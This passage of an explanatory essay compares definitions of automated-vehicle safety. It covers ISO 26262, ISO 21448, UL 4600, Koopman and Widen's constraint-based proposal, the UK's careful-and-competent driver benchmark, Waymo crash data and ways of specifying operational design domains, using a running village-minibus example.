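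UL 4600 would count the dead cow as a loss even if every passenger were unhurt. Whether the minibus was still safe would depend on the limit set in its safety case, and on whether the operating environment defined there included a farm road with an open gate. If it did not, the safety case did not cover this road, so the collision does not contradict it.

### A faultless stop on the rails

Now suppose a sheet of plastic blows in front of the minibus at the level crossing. The software can't identify the plastic and brakes, as its designers intended, but the minibus stops on the rails and a train hits it.

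Under ISO 26262 there was no hazard, because every part worked and the minibus behaved as designed. The standard would have covered the stop if a failed motor controller had caused it, even though the danger to the passengers would have been the same.

The stop on the rails is a safety failure under ISO 21448, because it is hazardous behaviour and the specification lacked an exception to the rule "stop when unsure". The team still has to notice this gap during the analysis, which may be hard if they think of stopping as the remedy for other hazards. Under UL 4600, damage to the train and the track would count along with the injuries.

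The answers change if a signaller halts the train in time. The minibus was still in danger, so its designers should treat the stop as evidence of risk. But the only actual consequence is that the train's passengers are late, like the 140 streetcar passengers in San Francisco. Delay is not harm under either ISO standard, and it does not clearly belong on UL 4600's list of losses.

### Why Koopman and Widen want new definitions

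Koopman and Widen argue that these definitions retain assumptions from when a human supervised the vehicle. Each of their four premises corresponds to a job they say the driver used to do.

ISO 21448 assumes that developers can find enough of the dangerous scenarios before release. That assumption may fail if hazards are "heavy-tailed", meaning that much of the risk comes from a very large number of individually rare ones. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of hazard and a vehicle meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average, so that it meets some hazard about every 1,000 miles. After a million miles of testing, the chance that the team has seen any particular kind is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. Even if the engineers fix every kind they have seen, the vehicle will meet an unfixed hazard about every 1,100 miles. If the same overall rate came from just ten kinds of hazard, a million miles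 would almost certainly have revealed them all.

**The vehicle has to enforce its own limits.** A claim that a vehicle is safe on dry roads means little unless something keeps it off wet ones. Koopman and Widen give the example of a sudden torrent of rain on a day with a sunny forecast. The designers foresaw such rain, but not when it would occur. Recognising that the vehicle has gone beyond its limits can be harder than stopping it. If the training data contained too few people in yellow clothing, the software might fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person and have no indication of the error.

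**Nobody designed the whole system.** The minibus shares the level crossing with a railway, a highway authority and the emergency services, and its engineers control none of them. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from a British automotive consortium, supports this premise. It sets out separate safety claims for the vehicle, its occupants and the road infrastructure, and warns that all of these claims could be true and the transport service as a whole could still harm people, for example because one organisation made a wrong assumption about another's work. MISRA adds that no single organisation is responsible for checking those assumptions. Koopman and Widen prefer fixed rules of behaviour to an analysis of every hazard at this level because nobody oversees the whole system.

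**The law and ethics forbid some ways of lowering total risk.** Suppose automation cut annual road deaths from 100 to 50 but doubled pedestrian deaths from 20 to 40. The net risk would be much lower, but many people would object, and pedestrians would have good reason to. Koopman and Widen also cite a recall of driving software that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. They argue that the software would probably still count as an unreasonable risk even if a study found that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions.

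Of these premises, the ethical one best supports a new definition. The open world makes risk estimates uncertain, but better monitoring after release, which UL 4600 already requires, could reduce some of that uncertainty. A standard could also add a requirement to enforce limits without redefining "safe". But even an engineer who knew every probability exactly could not tell from a total risk figure whether to accept 20 more pedestrian deaths in exchange for saving 70 other people.

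### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen propose that a system has acceptable safety when it meets all of its safety constraints, as shown by a safety case. A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on some other aspect of the system. Koopman and Widen would prefer engineers to write "acceptably safe" rather than "safe" alone when they need an adjective.

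The change is easiest to see in symbols. In its simplest form, the older approach multiplies the probability *p* of each loss by its severity *s*, adds up the results for a design *x*, and accepts the design if

Σ *p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ ≤ *R*,

where *R* is the most risk anyone will accept. In the new approach, the design has to pass every one of a list of tests:

*g*₁(*x*) ≤ *c*₁, *g*₂(*x*) ≤ *c*₂, …, *gₙ*(*x*) ≤ *cₙ*.

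The tests may include total risk and "positive risk balance", the requirement that automation should leave road users at less risk than human drivers do. But a good result on one test can't make up for failure on another, so the minibus's excellent record on the motorway would not excuse its stopping on the rails.

The definitions of risk and loss change to match. Risk includes both single events and patterns of losses, such as accidents concentrated in one poor district. Loss includes damage to the vehicle and "negative societal externalities", so the delayed train would count. According to a note, whether a loss occurred doesn't depend on who was to blame. This closes the gap in Pek and Althoff's method, which counts a stationary car as safe if any collision would be somebody else's fault.

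Koopman and Widen also change the definition of a safety case, deliberately removing the words that limit it to a given environment. The minibus operator could no longer answer a complaint about the cow by pointing out that livestock was outside the operational design domain (ODD). It would have to show what the minibus does when livestock appears. A safety case could still assign a human operator to keep a vehicle within its ODD, but some person or system would have to do that job.

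### Whether anyone could meet the new definition

Koopman and Widen write that acceptable safety must hold "regardless of the real-world environment", but they do not expect the vehicle to complete its journey in all conditions. When it has gone beyond its limits, it has to respond in a way that reduces the risk. On a flooded farm road, it would be enough for the minibus to notice the water and wait somewhere sensible.

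This answers only part of the objection, because the minibus does have to notice. Koopman and Widen describe that as a fundamental difficulty for machine learning, so nobody can promise that the minibus will notice every flood, costume or animal. Their definition of safety engineering allows for this by covering the whole life of the system, using feedback from the field to find and fix what the designers missed. That is sensible, but at any moment the vehicle may still be violating a constraint without anyone knowing.

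Whether a vehicle can meet a constraint therefore depends on how the constraint is worded. Every vehicle fails the rule "never stand on the rails", because a driveshaft can break anywhere. A good design might pass the rule "stand on the rails on fewer than one in ten million crossings", but that rule limits the probability of one kind of event. The proposal still uses risk thresholds, but it breaks one large threshold into many and adds some rules that are not about risk.

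Constraints can also contradict one another. Minimising risk always identifies a least bad design, whereas a list of constraints may have no solution. Passengers might require that the minibus never brake hard enough to throw them from their seats, and the farmer might require that it never hit a cow. On a road with a blind bend, the minibus could meet both demands only by driving very slowly, which the timetable might not allow. Koopman and Widen describe the task as "constrained optimization", but somebody has to decide which constraint to relax when no design meets them all.

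### Who sets the constraints

Under the proposal, constraints come from stakeholders, and the developer has to identify everyone who might suffer a loss. For the minibus, that means the railway, the fire service and the farmer as well as the passengers. This improves on ISO 26262, which does not specify who applies its "societal moral concepts". But Koopman and Widen, who present their definitions as the start of a discussion, do not say who decides which stakeholders to include or how to settle their disagreements.

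Other documents specify who decides whether a risk is acceptable, though that party is not always neutral. The American military standard MIL-STD-882E leaves the decision to a designated authority, which suits an army but has no obvious equivalent on a village road. *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a white paper from a group of companies, defines acceptable risk partly as what the developing company accepts. Koopman and Widen think this gives developers an "outsized vote", although the definition also includes legal and social criteria.

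The British defence standard instead requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". This can be stricter than ISO 26262, since engineers must reduce an already reasonable risk further if it is practicable to do so. Koopman and Widen worry that it can also be too lax for a new technology. If nobody has found a practicable way to make a vehicle recognise unfamiliar hazards, the risk may stay higher than the people exposed to it would accept.

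Direct published replies to Koopman and Widen are hard to find. Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) does not discuss their proposal, but contrasts with it by keeping a definition based on risk: "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The ethical difficulty is then in deciding what is "unacceptable", including who has to accept the risk and what they get in return. Habli wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in that decision, and wants it to consider how benefits and risks are distributed.

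Habli is more cautious about widening the definition of harm. He starts from physical injury and notes that property, psychological health and the environment were added later. He regards discrimination and loss of privacy as serious whether or not they belong under "safety", and would include them in the safety analysis where they are causally relevant. On this view, the doubled pedestrian deaths would be unacceptable because the risk falls unfairly on people who gain little from the vehicles, and no list of constraints is needed to reach that conclusion. His approach is simpler, but it relies on decision-makers to ask about fairness, whereas a written constraint would require them to.

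### Whether the old words would do

Habli's approach suggests that engineers could keep the existing terms and read them more broadly. "Unreasonable" could cover unfair patterns of risk, and a UL 4600 safety case could already include every constraint that Koopman and Widen want. Koopman and Widen anticipate this argument and reply that companies concerned mainly with compliance have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest reading. They add that "a standard should say what it means", without depending on outside guidance.

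The reply is persuasive for ISO 26262, because even a generous reading of the standard cannot treat a stop that involves no fault as a malfunction. The wording of the draft third edition also supports it. Koopman and Widen accept that such a standard may keep its narrower terms, provided that it does not prevent designers from using wider ones. The reply is weaker for UL 4600, where the problem is the freedom given to whoever writes the safety case. A company that would choose a convenient definition of "acceptable" could also choose a convenient list of stakeholders and constraints. New wording would make the omissions easier to spot, but an outsider would still have to look for them.

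The phrase "in a given environment" may not need to be removed either. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) keeps it in the definition of a safety case, but its top-level claim is that the system is sufficiently safe "throughout its entire operational life". To support that claim, the developer has to argue that the system is sufficiently safe within its defined operating context and remains so outside it, including on unplanned excursions. For the minibus and the cow, the developer would have to do much the same work as under Koopman and Widen's proposal.

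SACE does not define "sufficiently safe". Its template for a safety argument requires the developer to insert a definition and links to a further argument that the definition is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues explain that people may tolerate different risks from an autonomous system than from a conventional one, that new risks have to be weighed against benefits, and that ethical and legal questions also affect the definition. They place all of this outside the scope of the guidance and assume that an acceptable definition already exists. Version 1.1, published in July 2026, still does not provide one.

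## Safe as good driving: comparison with human drivers

The most familiar yardstick for "sufficiently safe" is the human driver, but "safer than a human" can mean at least three things. Positive risk balance requires that fewer people in total get hurt on the roads with automated vehicles than without them. The average-driver benchmark compares a vehicle's harm per mile with that of the average driver. The careful and competent driver benchmark applies to the driving itself, and a vehicle meets it by doing what a good driver would have done.

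Positive risk balance and the average-driver benchmark can give different answers. Suppose the drivers in a town cover 100 million miles a year and injure 100 people. Robotaxis then replace them all and injure 0.8 people per million miles, 20% fewer than the average driver. But the robotaxis are cheap, so people ride instead of walking, and the cars also drive empty between trips. If the town's total rises to 130 million miles a year, the robotaxis will injure 104 people, four more than the human drivers did.

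The average driver is also a lower standard than the careful driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. If those people drive 5% of the miles and cause 30% of the crashes, everyone else crashes at 0.70 / 0.95, or about 74%, of the average rate. A fleet with a crash rate 20% below average would still crash about 9% more often than drivers who were sober, rested and attentive.

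Judging how someone drives is different from counting their crashes, because a careful driver can hit a child who runs out from behind a van and a reckless one may get home without crashing. It is also quicker. An examiner can form a view of someone's driving in an hour, but an accurate crash rate takes millions of miles. British law already judges people by their driving as well as its results, and *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, a government research page, calls "careful and competent" the legal benchmark for human drivers.

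Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both behavioural competence and crash rate in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 competencies they looked for, and it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The two results agreed in this case, but a system could pass all 14 tests and still crash too often in situations that none of them covers.

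### What the British Act requires

Britain has put two of these benchmarks into law. The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Under the Act, the transport secretary must prepare a statement of safety principles and have particular regard to it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. They must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles, which is a positive risk balance.

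The government's draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (June 2026) sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act allows a higher one. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this unambitious for machines that never get tired. Industry respondents said that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way. The department also worried that a higher standard would go beyond international rules and delay the vehicles.

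Nobody clearly defined "careful and competent" either. Members of the public at six workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, though they liked it more when they learned that it meant better than average. They described such a driver in terms of behaviour rather than crash statistics. The most concrete version comes from the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, which is considering a test for automated lane-keeping based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

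The department therefore wrote its draft around behaviour. In shortened form, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, including road markings and temporary restrictions;
2. stay under control at all times, including during unexpected events;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for everyone;
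7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
10. suit the territory where it operates.

The department assumes that vehicles that behave this way will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers, and that this will make the roads safer. This prediction is plausible, but good driving does not guarantee less total harm, as the example of the town with 130 million miles shows.

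The statement is still a draft. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The government plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027, according to its announcement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* says both Houses must vote for it before it takes effect.

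### Why there is no number

Some people asked for a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance similar to that of the safest few per cent. The Department for Transport left this out of the draft, mainly because the data would not exist when it was needed. Britain has no self-driving vehicles in large-scale use, and a vehicle's collisions are only known after it has been allowed on the road.

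A rough calculation supports the department's position. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page gives human drivers a rate of 0.21 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles on the kinds of American city street where Waymo operates. Even with no such crashes, a new fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its true rate was lower, since e^(−0.21 × 14.3) is about 0.05. Twenty minibuses that each cover 100 miles a day would take nearly 20 years to drive that far.

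The department had other reasons for not setting a number. Human crash rates vary by type of road, so somebody would have to choose which rate to beat, and problems with some police forces' collision records make local comparisons unreliable. These are good reasons not to demand a number before authorisation, but weaker reasons for still having none once a fleet has driven enough miles. The Act requires the transport secretary to report on the vehicles' performance every year.

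### Cows, worn paint and local roads

Principle 3 of the draft covers "potential" hazards as well as existing ones. The draft does not mention livestock, but an open gate with cattle behind it on the minibus's farm road is a potential hazard. A vehicle that reacted only when a cow stepped onto the tarmac would arguably fall short of the principle, even if it braked in time. Principle 3 is closer to what the bus driver did when she slowed for the gate than anything in ISO 26262 is.

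It is less clear whether the cow's own safety matters. The draft refers to minimising harm but doesn't specify to whom, and the vulnerable road users it names are all people. Experts working on UN rules for automated driving discussed a similar question in May 2026, when the advocacy group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records that the UN text already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the question until July.

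Principle 4 matters most where road markings have worn away. It requires the vehicle to recognise the condition of the road and keep safe margins, so the minibus should slow down and leave more room where the centre line is gone. Principle 1 is little help there because the vehicle has no marking to obey.

Under Principle 9, the operator could instead comply by declaring that the minibus works only on roads with legible markings. The vehicle would then need to recognise when it was about to leave those limits and have a strategy for that. The two principles are in slight tension because a developer can either improve how the vehicle copes with bad roads or exclude them from the design, and the draft does not specify how much exclusion is acceptable.

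Under Principle 10, a company could not rely on a good safety record from somewhere else. Any comparison with human drivers has to use data from comparable places and circumstances, so ten million incident-free miles in Phoenix, Arizona, would be weak evidence of safety on a Welsh farm road with sheep on it. The comparison also has to be with British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, not with the average driver.

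### The UN regulation

The UN's draft regulation on automated driving systems uses nearly the same benchmark. According to the Department for Transport, the draft requires the driving system, "as a general concept", to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the rules, numbered Regulation 185, in June 2026. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month. But according to the formal treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, they count as adopted only if no more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so they cannot take effect before late January 2027.

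The regulation uses the competent and careful driver as a benchmark rather than a pass/fail test. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release than on strict tests. A parallel UN text for countries with a different approval system also centres on a safety case showing freedom from "unreasonable risk", according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The human benchmark helps specify what that vague phrase means.

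The requirement still gives manufacturers a lot of choice in how to meet it. A proposed amendment to the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let a manufacturer compare its vehicle with a reference driver, assess the vehicle's behaviours, or do both, with no approach presumed better. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement with quite different evidence, though each would have to explain its choice and account for national differences. A UN working party had a revised version of the guidance before it in September 2026.

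### What the crash figures show

Comparing crash rates requires mileage data, which few operators publish, so most of the evidence concerns Waymo. The draft British statement cites Waymo's own peer-reviewed research, which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. The research found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

Waymo has since updated the count to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. Over that distance it reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average drivers would have had on the same kinds of street (about 3 instead of the expected 58), and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo uses methods from the published papers but compiles the update itself.

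Outside researchers have found smaller reductions for less serious crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, cites a 2026 analysis by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. It found that driverless Waymo cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. The institute is not part of Waymo, but Waymo's page lists the institute's chief research officer under "research partners".

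Insurance claims are another measure, and they depend more on who was at fault. A study using Waymo's data from 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for the overall driving population. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports reductions of 86% and 90% against newer cars with modern driver assistance. Old cars in the baseline therefore explain very little of the difference.

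Waymo's reported safety advantage depends on the human baseline. The company reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Most of that gap comes from the human benchmarks, which are 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86. Waymo also raises the human benchmarks to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

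Empty cars also complicate the comparison. In federal reports, Jang found that 52% of crashes involving driverless cars involved a vehicle with no passenger. Among the more severe crashes, somebody was hurt in 28% of those with driverless cars and 66% of those with human drivers. Counting only robotaxis with a passenger raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty seats accounted for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars hurt fewer people when they crash, which counts towards a positive risk balance but is not evidence of good driving.

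The types of crash are more informative about the driving. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. For front-to-rear crashes the figures were 88 and 169, a much smaller improvement. This is roughly what one would expect of a car that rarely makes mistakes but cannot stop other drivers from hitting it. Jang's results fit this explanation. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. Jang found no sign in the driverless vehicles' motion at impact that abrupt braking had contributed to these collisions.

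These figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on the streets they use. They are probably safer than careful drivers there too, because attentive drivers could match an 82% reduction only if inattentive ones caused more than 80% of all injury crashes. But the human benchmarks exclude freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. None of this evidence covers the minibus's motorway or farm road.

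### A fleet that looks 70% safer

Even on roads that a fleet does use, a good average can hide a very bad result in rare conditions. Take an invented fleet and set the human risk per mile at 1 everywhere. The fleet's risk is 0.2 on 99.9% of its miles and 100 on the other 0.1%, perhaps where there are loose animals or standing water. Its overall risk is

0.999 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 100 ≈ 0.3.

The fleet is 70% safer than human drivers on average, but a hundred times more dangerous when there is a cow on the road. Miles with a cow on the road make up a thousandth of the fleet's driving and account for a third of the harm it causes.

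This might not show up in the crash record. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, and the fleet has driven 10 million. We would expect about two crashes on the ordinary miles and one on the 10,000 bad ones. There is a 37% chance of no crash at all on the bad miles, and a single one would look like a freak accident. If the company then expanded into the countryside and the bad share rose from 0.1% to 1%, the fleet's overall risk would be about 1.2 times that of human drivers, even though its record had been excellent and its software had not changed.

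Risk also varies between passengers, which an average doesn't show. Anyone who does more than about 0.8% of her travelling in the bad conditions would be safer with a human driver. On a ten-mile trip that is about 130 metres, so one badly handled level crossing and its approach could put her over the threshold.

### Whether the total is what matters

One can reply that the total number of injuries is still what counts. Suppose human drivers would have injured 1,000 people over the same distance, 999 of them in ordinary conditions and one in the rare ones. The fleet injures about 200 in ordinary conditions and 100 in the rare ones. Banning it because of those 100 would mean about 700 more injured people, whose injuries would be just as bad even though the accidents were of a familiar kind. Human driving also distributes harm unfairly, for example when a drunk driver hits someone.

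This argument rules out rejecting a fleet merely because its failures look strange, but it does not justify doing nothing about the rare conditions. If the company can recognise them in advance and have people drive those miles, the overall risk falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Someone who cares only about the overall risk should want that change more than almost any other. The conflict is real only when nobody can identify the dangerous miles or the vehicle cannot avoid them, as with the minibus that has only one road out of the village.

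In that case, one objection is that automation transfers risk from some people to others. Of the 100 people injured in the rare conditions, 99 would have been unharmed if humans had kept driving, while the benefit goes to about 800 other people, mostly elsewhere. The 99 might include a farmer who never uses the service and was never asked. Many people accept imposing some risk on others for a large enough common benefit, but it is hard to justify a hundredfold increase in the farmer's risk to her by citing a lower average risk.

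The fairness objection is about which groups bear the risk, as in Koopman and Widen's example of pedestrian deaths doubling while total deaths fell. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists, so there is no sign that its passengers are safer at the expense of people outside the car. However, its charts divide the results by city and type of crash, which would not isolate the effects of fog, floods or animals.

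The Department for Transport takes the fairness objection seriously. It says that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group of road users, and in principle 6 it tells developers to avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group. It seems to mean kinds of road user, such as cyclists and pedestrians, so people who live beside a stretch of road that automated vehicles handle badly may not count as a group.

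The careful and competent benchmark works better for the invented fleet, because under it skill in one place does not make up for incompetence in another. Nobody would call a driver competent if they were superb in town but a hundred times worse than normal around cattle. But an examiner would discover this weakness only by testing the vehicle around cattle.

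## The operating environment: how it is described and how much must be included

Engineers are likely to test the minibus around cattle only if cattle appear in its operational design domain (ODD), because they use the ODD to choose test scenarios and to check that training data cover enough situations. In *Defining the operating environment*, a page of University of York guidance on road vehicles, Hawkins warns that engineers may never consider a condition the ODD leaves out, which can lead to hazards nobody anticipated.

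### Three groups of attributes

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), known as ISO 34503, is the international standard for specifying an operational design domain (ODD). It is in its first edition and applies mainly to Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Britain's PAS 1883 dates from 2020, and its current edition, BSI's *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (2025), is a guide to applying the ISO standard. BSI cut the content that ISO 34503 had superseded and added attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, such as cyclists and pedestrians.

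A draft of the standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), divides the attributes of an environment into three groups. Scenery elements, such as lanes, signs, junctions and road surfaces, have a fixed location. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and the vehicle's data connection. Dynamic elements are those that move, including the vehicle itself.

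The grouping influences what people remember to include. The 2020 edition of PAS 1883 used the same three groups. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the British government, found the standard's list of weather conditions useful because brainstorming might miss some of them. But it found little detail under dynamic elements and favoured separate entries for cars, pedestrians, cyclists and animals. Engineers using the 2020 list had to think of animals unprompted, whereas a Canadian scheme that Hawkins describes, from the Waterloo Intelligent Systems Engineering Lab, makes them one of its five top-level groups.

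Some conditions are easy to miss even when the taxonomy covers them. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems*, give the example of Canton Avenue, unofficially the world's steepest street, which is less than four miles from downtown Pittsburgh. Cars slide down it in winter. A developer who drew a circle around the city centre could include the street without noticing. Koopman and Fratrik also recommend that the ODD cover local driving customs, the age of the map data, and which rare events are in scope, such as a police officer stopping the vehicle.

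### Listing what is allowed or what is excluded

An ODD also needs a rule for whatever it does not mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius et al., 2025) describes a restrictive mode, which excludes anything the ODD does not specify, and a permissive mode, which includes it.

If an ODD omits cattle because nobody thought of them, a cow on the road is outside the ODD in restrictive mode and inside it in permissive mode. The minibus brakes the same way in both cases, but under the permissive ODD its developer has claimed that it is safe around cattle without considering them. The restrictive mode is therefore the more cautious default, and it is the only one that *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) adopts. Writers can also set the mode for individual attributes.

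A restrictive list can still include more than its author meant. Under ISO's draft, naming a broad attribute also includes all of its predefined sub-attributes, so "rainfall" covers a cloudburst. A developer whose system can handle only light rain has to specify rainfall of less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. Limits can also depend on one another. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle may travel at up to 70 kilometres an hour in dry weather but only 40 in rain.

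ASAM (2025), an association that writes standards for vehicle development and testing, has released OpenODD, a machine-readable format for these rules. Its earlier concept paper explains that an ODD can be complete only relative to a taxonomy. The writer must classify every attribute in the taxonomy as inside or outside the ODD, but the taxonomy can never be exhaustive. An ODD could therefore pass a completeness check and still omit cattle if the taxonomy has no entry for them.

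### The ODD and the conditions on the road

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, separates the ODD from the conditions a vehicle actually meets. Each attribute of the environment has a set of possible values, *D*₁ to *Dₙ*. The operational domain (OD) contains every combination of those values:

OD = *D*₁ × *D*₂ × … × *Dₙ*.

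The ODD contains only the combinations that satisfy the vehicle's written specification:

ODD = {*c* ∈ OD : *c* satisfies the specification}.

The current operational domain (COD) is the combination of conditions the vehicle is in now. The vehicle is within its operational design domain (ODD) if and only if COD ∈ ODD.

For example, an OD with two of Shakeri's attributes, road type (motorway, regional or rural) and pedestrian (present or absent), has 3 × 2 = 6 combinations. If the designers allow only motorways without pedestrians, the ODD contains one of the six. When somebody gets out of a broken-down car and walks along the motorway, the COD changes from (motorway, absent) to (motorway, present). The autonomous vehicle is then outside its ODD, although neither the vehicle nor its specification has changed.

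If there is a cow on the motorway instead, the COD is still (motorway, absent) because neither attribute refers to animals, so the calculation places the vehicle inside its ODD. Shakeri calls this rule the "permissive assumption", meaning that a specification allows all values of any attribute it omits. An engineer could declare the list restrictive, so that the specification excludes the cow, but the software cannot check for a condition it has no variable for. How a vehicle can detect the edge of its ODD is a separate problem.

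The example also shows that Shakeri's OD is smaller than the operating environment, because it contains only the attributes that somebody has listed. ASAM uses the same term for "what the world actually is", so its OD includes the cow that is missing from the model.

Shakeri objects to the phrase "ODD taxonomy" because the attributes describe the world, while an ODD belongs to a particular vehicle and changes with its sensors. The distinction affects how people compile the list of attributes. A team that starts from what its minibus can handle may leave out cattle, which it would probably include if it started from what turns up on farm roads.

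ISO's draft also uses the term "target operational domain" for the conditions where a vehicle will actually be deployed. HORIBA MIRA wants the description of this domain to name the specific route. It argues, for example, that testing a system only in Greenwich and Coventry should not qualify it for a route in Milton Keynes, because roads vary too much for "go-anywhere" approvals to be practicable in the foreseeable future.

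### York's alternative: three linked descriptions

Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, consider the ODD an insufficient basis for safety work, partly because people disagree about what it is. They list six published definitions, ranging from the conditions a system is designed for to everything it can be exposed to on the road. Their replacement, the "context of safe operation", links three descriptions:

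- The operational domain model covers the surroundings the system may have to interact with, its working hours and any areas its customer has put out of bounds.
- The autonomous capabilities are what the system can sense, understand, decide and do by itself.
- The operating scenarios are the actions and events it may go through as it carries out its tasks.

Osborne and Hawkins give the example of a driverless shuttle between an airport terminal and its car parks. To judge how serious a failure of the front laser sensor would be, an analyst has to know what the shuttle is doing, what is around it and which situations could follow, such as people stepping onto a pedestrian crossing in heavy rain.

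The same is true of the minibus that stopped on the rails for a sheet of plastic. The level crossing belongs in the domain model, stopping when unsure is a capability, and the plastic blowing across the road is part of a scenario. Three specialists who each reviewed one description could miss the danger, because it appears only when someone reads all three together. Osborne and Hawkins therefore want a change to any one of them to trigger a reassessment of the others.

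### An exhaustive taxonomy or a coarse first draft

Osborne and Hawkins compare two ways of writing the domain part of the model. One is to list every conceivable object in the environment and describe each one by attributes such as size, material, colour and texture. People would have entries for their height, age, clothing and headgear. The other is to begin with a few broad categories and add detail only when a safety analysis shows a need.

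They prefer the coarse draft because the exhaustive list leads to requirements to detect and classify everything on it. Developers might then pay for sensors the system does not need, or fit the software too closely to the listed examples. Nobody knows at an early stage which details contribute to a hazard. The list also grows quickly, since ten features with four possible values each give 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations.

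Osborne and Hawkins tried the coarse approach on a robot that delivers small packages around a university building. The first draft of their model covered little more than rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift. The robot had to detect objects to keep its distance from them, but did not yet have to identify them. The safety analysis then identified three objects that were hard for the chosen sensors to detect: a cardboard box, an office chair on five castors and a transparent container. In laboratory tests, no single sensor detected all three in every kind of light. The team added those objects to the model, along with values for the brightness and angle of the light.

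Broad categories also cover cases that a detailed list omits. If a car meets an animal missing from a list of 40 species, the category "large animal" still covers it. However, a broad category can hide an important detail, such as the kangaroo's hop, which disrupted distance measurement in Volvo's prototypes. An exhaustive taxonomy sorted by height and body type would have missed it too. Finding the problem required comparing how the animal moves with how the car measures distance, and York's method at least requires analysts to consider surroundings and capabilities together.

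The evidence for the method is thin. Osborne and Hawkins acknowledge that they have demonstrated it on only one application, in an office, which contains far fewer surprises than a road. Felske and colleagues propose a similar loop for farm machinery, in which scenarios expose gaps in the ODD and engineers revise it until it stops changing, but they demonstrate it on constructed examples. Hawkins's road guidance also suggests starting with a coarse description, and using the published taxonomies to check for known issues. Combining safety analysis with taxonomies seems better than using either alone, because a safety analysis cannot refine a category that is missing from the first draft.

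### An ODD for the minibus

A short ODD for the village minibus might look like this. It is restrictive, so anything not listed is excluded.

| Group | Allowed |
|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Village car park; marked rural roads; one level crossing; motorway |
| Environmental conditions | Daylight; dry weather or rain below 2.5 mm an hour; no fog, snow or ice; working mobile connection |
| Dynamic elements | Motor vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians; the minibus at up to 60 mph on the motorway and 30 mph on rural roads, or 20 mph on rural roads in rain |

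This ODD allows "rural roads" but not the livestock sometimes found on them, probably without anyone having decided to exclude livestock. In ISO's scheme, roads are scenery but cows are not, because they move, so an ODD that allows rural roads does not automatically include cows. A cow is also not clearly a "traffic agent", which ISO's draft defines as "anyone who uses a road". A busy reviewer might still approve the ODD because it looks reasonable.

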